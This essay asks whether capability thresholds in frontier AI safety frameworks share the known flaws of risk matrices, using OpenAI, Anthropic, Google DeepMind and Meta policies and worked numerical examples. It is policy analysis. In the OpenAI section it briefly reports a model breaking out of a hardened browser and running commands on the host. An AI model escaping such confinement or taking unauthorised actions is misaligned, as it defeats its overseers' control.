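# Do capability thresholds in frontier AI policies share the flaws of risk matrices?

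## Risk matrices, capability thresholds and the question that joins them

A risk matrix is a table for rating hazards. One side lists categories of likelihood, the other lists categories of severity, and each cell holds a rating, usually a colour or a word such as "high". Governments, armed forces and engineering firms use risk matrices widely, but risk analysts have published serious criticisms of them since the 2000s. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, set out how they will handle severe risks in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Under these policies, a company checks what a model can do and adds stronger safeguards once the model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold. Risk matrices and capability thresholds both turn something continuous and uncertain into a few labelled categories, and in both the label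 determines what action to take. This raises the question of whether capability thresholds have the faults that analysts found in risk matrices.

### How a risk matrix works

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, plots the country's most serious risks on a grid of five rows and five columns. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. They give the chance that an event occurs within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. The impact categories are "minor", "limited", "moderate", "significant" and "catastrophic". Officials rate the worst plausible version of each event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They put a future pandemic in the 5–25% band with catastrophic impact. Local emergency planners use the same method. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix*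 (2026) has the same five probability bands and a key of four ratings, from "low" to "critical".

Other matrices have words on both sides. A briefing from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, reproduces the one in the American military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
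| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

To rate a hazard, an engineer picks a row and a column and reads the rating in the cell where they meet. A critical failure that happens occasionally and a catastrophic failure with a remote chance of happening are both rated "Serious".

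Risk matrices have a very wide range of uses. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists uses including terrorism analysis, highway construction, climate change and company-wide risk management. In the petroleum industry alone, a search for the term in one technical database returned 527 papers, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also accepts a matrix as one way to express a risk estimate and gives "unlikely" probability combined with "high" impact as an example.

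Risk matrices are attractive because they fit on one page and a committee can fill one in with very little data. Whether they lead to better decisions is much less clear, and Cox found little research that rigorously checked. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) later reported two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than a short paragraph of text. Those experiments tested lay readers, though, and most criticism of matrices concerns how the rating in a cell relates to the size of the risk.

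### Expected harm and ordinal scales

To say that a rating is wrong, one needs something to compare it with. The usual yardstick is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Suppose that each year a plant has a 2% chance of an explosion that would kill 100 people and a 10% chance of a leak that would kill five. The expected harm is 2 deaths a year from the explosion plus 0.5 from the leak, or 2.5 in total. Expected harm is the simplest measure of what a risk rating is supposed to track, but it has limits. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, yet many people would work harder to prevent the second.

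The calculation needs real quantities. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, it makes sense to call one value twice another. An ordinal scale gives only an order. School grades are ordinal, and so are finishing places in a race, which show that the runner in second place beat the runner in fourth but not by how much. The categories of a risk matrix are also ordinal, even when they are numbered 1 to 5. Few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but the multiplication looks natural once the words become a 4 and a 3, and many organisations do it to get a risk score.

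The British bands show how far off the result can be. Likelihood category 2 covers 0.2–1% and category 4 covers 5–25%, so a "4" stands for probabilities 25 times as large as a "2". The impact scale has no fixed ratio between steps; Sutherland and colleagues, describing an earlier edition of the register, call it ordinal. A hazard with likelihood 2 and impact 4 scores 8, as does one with likelihood 4 and impact 2, but their expected harms match only if an impact of 4 is 25 times as bad as an impact of 2. If it is 100 times as bad, the rarer hazard carries about four times the expected harm of the other; if it is five times as bad, it carries about a fifth. Adding the ranks would work better if every step on both scales meant "five times as much", because it would then be like adding logarithms, but someone would first have to define the impact steps that way. The labels are also part of the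 problem, since participants understood the matrix better when Sutherland and colleagues numbered the categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

In a more everyday example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives the car 6 and the plane 4, so the car ranks as the worse polluter. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, which understates the difference.

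Three criticisms of risk matrices bear on AI policy:

- *Coarse categories.* Hazards that differ enormously in size can receive the same rating, an effect known as range compression.
- *Ambiguous likelihood words.* Two assessors can agree that an event is "unlikely" while holding very different probabilities in mind.
- *Rank reversals.* The smaller of two risks can receive the higher rating, as the car did.

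Cox gave the mathematical case for the first and last of these, and also warned that users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

### Capability thresholds and if-then rules

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies differ considerably in detail, but their underlying logic is an if-then rule. If a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and if they are not ready, the company waits.

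The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one such rule in detail. The "if" part is that a model can advise a malicious person, step by step, so well that this person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" part is that the developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. This is necessary because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model, or even keep it.

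These protections are called safeguards, and the rule that blocks release until they are ready is called a gate. Some companies have a single threshold that a model must not cross. Others use a series of thresholds with stricter safeguards at each higher one, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. The range of ability between one threshold and the next is a capability tier, and every model within it faces the same requirements.

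The threshold in the Carnegie example is meant to capture uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. The Carnegie Endowment paper explains the idea with an imaginary experiment. Two groups of reasonably talented non-experts get the same time, money, equipment and search engines, and are told to build a particular weapon. One group also gets the AI model. If 2 in 100 succeed without the model and 12 in 100 succeed with it (invented numbers), the uplift is ten percentage points. Nobody can run this experiment, since it would mean making the weapon. Testers instead use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that pose similar difficulties. More often they use written questions that are easier than the real task, reasoning that a model that fails the easy version would also fail the hard one.

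Uplift also depends on what the second group has to work with. Many frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with people who have no AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises this practice because it can gradually make intolerable risk seem normal. If five successive models each add two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each looks like a small step from its predecessor, but the fifth is ten points above the baseline without AI. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists without it, so the figure means little until someone states what "already exists" includes.

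Safeguards then reduce the risk, and what remains is the residual risk. Safety engineers have long used the term. An earlier edition of the American military standard, quoted in the NDIA briefing, defined it as the mishap risk left once engineers have applied or exhausted every mitigation technique. In their commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, AI companies promised to release a model only if they judge that residual risks would stay below their thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or release it at all. With the invented numbers, if safeguards defeat nine in ten attempts to get help from the model, an uplift of ten points shrinks to about one point on average.

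One more step connects this to expected harm. For deliberate misuse of a given kind, the harm a model adds is roughly

number of people who try × uplift that remains after safeguards × harm per success.

With ten attempts, an uplift of one percentage point remaining after safeguards, and 5,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is 500 deaths. A capability threshold deals mainly with the uplift before safeguards are applied. It may also loosely specify the deaths per success by naming the kind of weapon, but it does not specify the number of attempts.

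Capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, but companies' policies mostly don't state how one translates into the other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that a limit on risk itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm, would be more principled. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk limits to help decide where to set them, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and capabilities are easier to test. People defend risk matrices in much the same way, arguing that the categories are crude but that the numbers that would replace them don't exist or can't be trusted.

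### When a flaw carries over

Risk matrices and capability thresholds have a similar excuse, but they differ in structure and use. A risk matrix combines a likelihood scale with a severity scale, while a set of capability tiers usually has one scale and no measure of likelihood. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes companies as sorting capabilities into levels by the potential magnitude of their impact, which would make the tiers most like the severity scale alone. An emergency planner uses a matrix to compare dozens of hazards and decide which to fund first. A company applying a capability threshold has to decide whether to release a single model, and with what protections. A criticism that seriously undermines the use of matrices for ranking hazards may therefore be irrelevant to the company's decision.

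Each criticism therefore has to pass two tests. The tiers inherit a flaw only if they share the feature that causes it in a matrix. An inherited flaw matters only if it can change which safeguards a company applies or whether it releases a model.

Multiplying ranks illustrates the first part. The car outscored the plane because someone multiplied ordinal numbers. If a company never multiplies or adds its tiers, its policy can't produce rank reversals this way, and anyone who suspects them has to identify another possible cause.

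Two models can fall in the same tier even if one has ten times the expected harm of the other before safeguards. This is range compression, a flaw that capability thresholds share with risk matrices. If the tier's safeguards are strong enough for the more dangerous model, both can be released safely, and a finer scale would at most spare the less dangerous model some unnecessary protection. If the safeguards are adequate only for the less dangerous model, sharing a tier allows the release of a model that a finer scale would have held back.

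This standard is deliberately narrow. Vague or inconsistent thresholds cause other problems. Ziosi and colleagues complain that companies' uneven use of them makes it hard for regulators and customers to understand the risks and the choices developers make. Under the test, such confusion counts only when it changes a safeguard or a release decision. A bad category may lead a company to release a dangerous model or to hold up one whose residual risk was acceptable.

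## How the companies' tiers and gates work

Following a real decision through the companies' policies makes them easier to compare with a risk matrix. In the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the highest threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks. The threshold concerned cyberattacks.

### From threat scenario to release

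The process starts with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could lead to a particular disaster. OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if it can trace a plausible path from that ability to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The ability must be measurable. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list that year because it did not fit the criteria.

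OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each area. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

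OpenAI then evaluates the model with automated tests. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. They can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts. OpenAI treats all these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

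An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it or needs more study. For Astra this took several weeks. On August 7, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model was at Critical. It confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had, among other things, broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer.

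The tier determines which safeguards the model needs. At High, OpenAI must secure the model during development and have protections against misuse before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure those safeguards and how well they must perform. For Astra, staff considered both a malicious user directing the model to attack someone and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated classifiers that look for signs of abuse, have to handle the requests the model doesn't refuse.

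The last step is the release decision. The Safety Advisory Group must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on September 3, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

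The gate led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, but it worked less automatically than the written rule suggests. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-level safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as work to come. By then many Astra tasks were on hold, while some training and testing continued under stricter controls. Arguably those controls were the specification the framework required. Even so, OpenAI was working out the safeguards while it was already developing the model that needed them.

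### OpenAI's changing scales

The first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI used a scorecard to record each model's level in every area, with and without safeguards. Fortune (2025) described the April 2025 revision as a loosening. OpenAI had previously said it would not release models above "medium risk", but now it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate precautions.

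The difference is partly in the labels. Under the old scorecard, good safeguards could lower a model's rating from high to medium. Now a model with High capability keeps that label regardless of its safeguards, which OpenAI assesses separately. The company dropped the two lower levels because they had played no practical role in its work under the framework. The old scorecard was closer to a risk matrix in one respect, because its final label was meant to describe the risk after accounting for safeguards.

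OpenAI's framework says it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are narrower than Fortune's account, which also said that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

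In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which it said shows how the company meets legal requirements in places such as California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three numbered tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model). It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. For weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the older High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry almost word for word. The cyber tiers are also very close to the older thresholds. Tier 1 covers weaker abilities, which brings back the kind of lower category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

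The definition of severe harm, however, now includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework's figures are at least 20 times higher for deaths and at least 100 times higher for losses, yet nearly the same descriptions of ability define the tiers. If the thresholds depended closely on the size of the harm, they should have changed with the definition. The casualty figure seems to help determine which dangers get a scale, while the points on that scale are set on some other basis.

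### Anthropic's move from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. In announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models at those levels.

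The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company gradually moved away from its system of levels. At first "ASL" referred both to a class of models and to the safeguards for that class. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and defined capability thresholds separately, so that it could match protections to specific abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Critics of risk matrices say something similar about the matrices' categories.

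Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the ladder of levels with a table of separate thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
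| AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced groups |
| AI with extensive access to sensitive systems that could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
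| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and test the models' alignment | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, company insiders and the AI itself |

The first two rows form a sequence, from known weapons to new ones, but the other two describe different kinds of danger, so the four don't form a single scale. The sabotage threshold also depends on usage as well as capability. A model crosses it only if people rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, so Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold".

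One way to cross the research threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, with automation of research as a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, so progress has doubled if one year brings the 81-fold increase (9 × 9) that would normally take two. Anthropic revised this threshold twice between April and July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define precisely.

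Version 3.0 changed both what counts as sufficient protection and whether Anthropic promises to provide it. On the first point, the company says a fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid" and that it can't yet specify in detail which measures will make those models safe. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to show and which attackers its argument must cover.

A May 2025 change to the older policy helps explain the appeal. In the same month that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. On this view, the few employees capable of stealing it added little to the risk. If that reasoning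 is right, the earlier requirement was stricter than the threat warranted. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

When the requirement is a strong argument, a developer no longer passes simply by having the listed controls. Anthropic expects the first threshold to require good evidence that attackers can't easily and repeatedly get around the safeguards, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights. For the second, the evidence must also cover well-funded teams. That would probably require security close to SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND to prevent theft by state-level attackers. The drawback is that someone has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge.

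Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations that it will not commit to following alone. Its main reason is that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that some of the strictest measures may be impossible without government help. Anthropic also found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it, which weakened the public case for joint action. It says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

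The gate is correspondingly weaker. Anthropic commits to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models past the research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In other situations, Anthropic may pause but isn't required to. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide based on a Risk Report, which must describe the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case rests largely on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve.

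In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worry most about the end of the implied promise to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. This worried them less than it otherwise would have, because they already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and because a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. They also point out that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it removed, and that it did not lower any existing protection.

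Williams and Freund mention another argument for the change. Under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The same problem affects any category with unwanted consequences for the company that declares it. A fixed gate binds a company only if the company is willing to report reaching it.

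On balance, they prefer openness about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. They value the Risk Reports but object that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. A later amendment, in effect since April 2026, partly addresses this complaint by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers.

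OpenAI has moved in a similar direction for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that companies make in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, and it has not replaced the High and Critical thresholds.

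### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's policy has stayed closer to its original form. The company has published four versions since May 2024, including version 3.1 in April 2026. They center on Critical Capability Levels, which the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses to identify when a model could pose a severe risk. In September 2025, the company narrowed their definitions to the threats that need the strictest treatment and described a wider assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

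Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, for less extreme risks. Those areas now have two levels on their scale, and the company assesses each separately. The weapons section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has one assessment for the critical level and another for the tracked level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

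In the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, Meta started with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and identified scenarios that could produce them. It then set its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out one of those scenarios. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for which abilities to track.

### Severity, likelihood and the hidden table

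In a risk matrix, an assessor rates severity and likelihood separately for each hazard. The companies consider severity mostly at the start, when they decide which scenarios deserve a threshold. OpenAI, for example, sets a minimum of thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Once a scenario meets that minimum, nobody has to rate it as "major" or "catastrophic", because the policy covers only disasters.

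But severity is not fully settled at that point, and the tiers also reflect likelihood. In biology, OpenAI expects a High model to make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent, because more people could carry them out. A Critical model could enable a new agent that kills millions. Reaching High is therefore mostly an increase in likelihood, and moving from High to Critical is mostly an increase in severity. Anthropic's first two thresholds follow a similar pattern. The first concerns people with basic technical training, and the second concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The tiers therefore only roughly resemble a matrix's severity scale, because a single label can reflect both severity and likelihood.

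Likelihood matters again when a company judges its safeguards. OpenAI says it evaluates how likely severe harm is under the conditions of an actual release, with safeguards counted. It then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it attaches no probability to those words. OpenAI goes further in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers it publishes still describe abilities, with no bands of probability like those in the British register. Anthropic's standard is that attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which limits the change in probability without giving a number.

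Capability and safeguards together form a two-way table, although the companies don't draw one. For release to the public, OpenAI's rules amount to this:

| Capability | Safeguards below the High standard | Safeguards at the High standard | Safeguards at the Critical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | Release | Release | Release |
| High | Hold | Release | Release |
| Critical | Hold | Hold | Release |

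This table looks very much like a risk matrix. The harm a model could do increases down the rows, and the chance that it does that harm decreases from left to right. The cells contain decisions instead of ratings, but many organisations that use risk matrices attach a decision to each rating. The columns are less distinct in practice than the table suggests, because OpenAI had not specified the Critical standard in 2025 and the Safety Advisory Group judges each set of safeguards on its evidence.

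The table also omits how many people will try to use a model to cause harm. Its rows give some information about uplift and harm per success, and its columns about how much of the uplift the safeguards remove. The number of attackers can affect the table indirectly, since OpenAI counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, as it did with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. But two models with the same access rules can fall in the same cell even if one has ten times as many would-be attackers.

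OpenAI and Anthropic handle the comparison with a world without AI more carefully than many frameworks do. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new weapons. A fixed date prevents the baseline from rising with each new model. However, other companies' models can still affect later decisions, when OpenAI considers the risk that already exists from other releases or when Anthropic argues from marginal risk. A model could therefore cross a threshold measured against 2021 and still be released with weaker safeguards because a competitor's release had since raised the existing risk.

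Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adds or multiplies the labels. OpenAI's rules work by lookup, like the American military matrix. The arithmetic that ranked the leaking car above the leaking plane therefore has no counterpart here. Other features of a matrix do appear, to different degrees:

| Policy | Ordered capability scale | Where likelihood enters | Standard for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | Judgement of the safeguards | High standard described, Critical left open in 2025 |
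| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers for each of three dangers | Estimates of probability, with no published bands | In proportion to the risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Only from known to new weapons | "Significantly more likely" | ASL-3 for current protections, a strong argument as the wider recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Tracked and critical levels in some areas | Decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Includes numbered security levels |

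OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the closest of these to a risk matrix because it pairs ordered tiers with safeguard standards. Anthropic has moved furthest from that format by giving up most of its ordered categories, and much now depends on what its staff and reviewers accept as a strong argument.

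## Coarse categories: very different risks under one label

OpenAI's scales have no levels between High and Critical. A model that barely reaches High gets the same label as one that falls just short of Critical, even if the second is far more dangerous. This problem, called range compression, is one of the faults Cox found in risk matrices in 2008.

### How much a matrix can tell apart

A cell in a risk matrix might cover hazards with a probability between 1% and 10% and a death toll between 10 and 100. The mildest hazard in the cell has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths (1% × 10) and the worst has 10 (10% × 100), a hundred times as many. As the UK Ministry of Defence explains in *Safety Risk Matrices*, every cell has this hundredfold range if the matrix's bands each span a factor of ten.

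The range is even wider where a category has no upper limit. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) describes a scale whose top category, "catastrophic", starts at losses of $20 million. A $20 million accident gets the same score as one costing $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil-well blowout.

Range compression also limits how many hazards a matrix can rank. According to Cox, typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. This standard is strict because the two ratings alone must show which risk is larger, with no chance of a tie or a mistake.

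The exact share depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are spread. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining Cox's argument, uses the simplest case, in which a hazard's probability and impact are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a 2×2 matrix cuts both scales at 0.5, a quarter of all hazards fall in each cell. The matrix rates the cell with high probability and high impact "high", the opposite corner "low" and the other two cells "medium". A low hazard has an expected loss of at most 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and a high one has at least 0.25, so the order of such a pair is certain. A medium hazard can have an expected loss anywhere from 0 to 0.5, overlapping both. Only a pair with one high and one low hazard passes the test, and the chance of drawing one is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or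 12.5%.

The share depends on the size of the matrix and how the hazards are distributed. In a 4×4 matrix, the only colouring that meets Cox's consistency conditions has seven low cells and four high ones, which raises the share to 22%. The share falls if most hazards are either rare and disastrous or common and minor, because fewer of them are in the low-risk and high-risk corners. If each of those corners of the 2×2 matrix held 20% of the hazards instead of 25%, the share would be 8%.

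Under the original uniform assumptions, the 2×2 matrix ranks about 58% of hazard pairs correctly, gives 37.5% the same rating and ranks about 5% in the wrong order. Its main weakness is therefore the ties. They are a serious problem for a planner who can fix only half of the "medium" hazards, because the ratings don't help choose which half. They matter less to a company deciding whether to release a single model.

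### The range inside a capability tier

OpenAI's scale for AI self-improvement shows how wide a tier can be. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One sign of Critical is that a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. By that measure, a model that cut the time to 15 weeks and one that cut it to five could both be High.

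The range can be even wider for deliberate misuse, because a tier does not limit the number of attempts. If two models are in the same tier but the number of attempts, the uplift and the harm per success are each ten times as large for one of them, its expected harm before safeguards is 1,000 times as large.

Like the oil industry's "catastrophic" category, the Critical tier has no upper limit. GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical in cybersecurity, so a successor with ten times the expected harm would get the same label.

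Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In the same update, it split its threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower one covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. If abilities form a continuum, where to divide it is partly a choice, and a company can reasonably revise that choice.

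### When a shared label changes the decision

A wide tier does no harm if the company would do the same thing with every model in it. A company can hold a model back, offer it to selected customers or release it to everyone, and it has a limited number of safeguards to choose from. However finely it measured the risk, it would still have to choose among these few options, and most of the detail would not affect its decision.

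Weather services routinely group very different risks under one warning. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the example of a rule to issue a warning if and only if there is at least a 10% chance of a gust above 90 km/h. A forecaster who follows this rule issues the same warning at 12% and at 80%, which is a flaw only if people should act differently at 80%.

To see when grouping does cause harm, compare two packages of safeguards. Let r be a model's expected harm without safeguards. Each package has a cost c, which includes delay, engineering work and lost legitimate use, and it leaves a fraction f of the harm. The total burden is then

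c + (f × r).

Suppose the standard package costs $10 million and leaves 10% of the harm, while the strong package costs $55 million and leaves 1%. These figures are invented, and measuring harm in dollars assumes that someone has already made the difficult judgement of putting a money value on lives. If r is the harm without either package, in millions of dollars, the two packages are equally good when 10 + 0.1r = 55 + 0.01r, which gives r = 500.

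| Expected harm without safeguards | Total burden, standard package | Total burden, strong package | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 56 | Standard |
| 500 | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 155 | Strong |

Grouping models from 50 to 400 in one tier does no harm, even though the worst is eight times as dangerous as the mildest, because the standard package is best for all of them. A tier from 400 to 600 is much narrower but contains the break-even point, so whichever package the policy requires will be wrong for some of its models, though the loss from using the wrong package is at most 9. The loss is much larger when a tier extends far beyond the break-even point. If a policy assigned the standard package to everything from 100 to 10,000, the loss for the most dangerous model would be 855.

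Too much protection can waste at most 45, the difference in cost between the packages, while the harm from too little protection grows with the danger of the model. So it makes sense to choose safeguards for the most dangerous model in a tier and accept some waste on the others. This approach fails in a tier with no upper limit, because no fixed package will be strong enough for every model that might enter it.

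Cuts also separate similar models, but this does little harm if the cut is well placed. With a cut at 500, models at 490 and 510 get different safeguards. Giving either one the wrong package would add less than 1 to its total burden, because the packages are almost equally good there. A badly placed cut does more harm. If the policy puts the cut at 2,000, a model at 1,900 gets the standard package and a total burden of 200. The strong package would have reduced that to 74.

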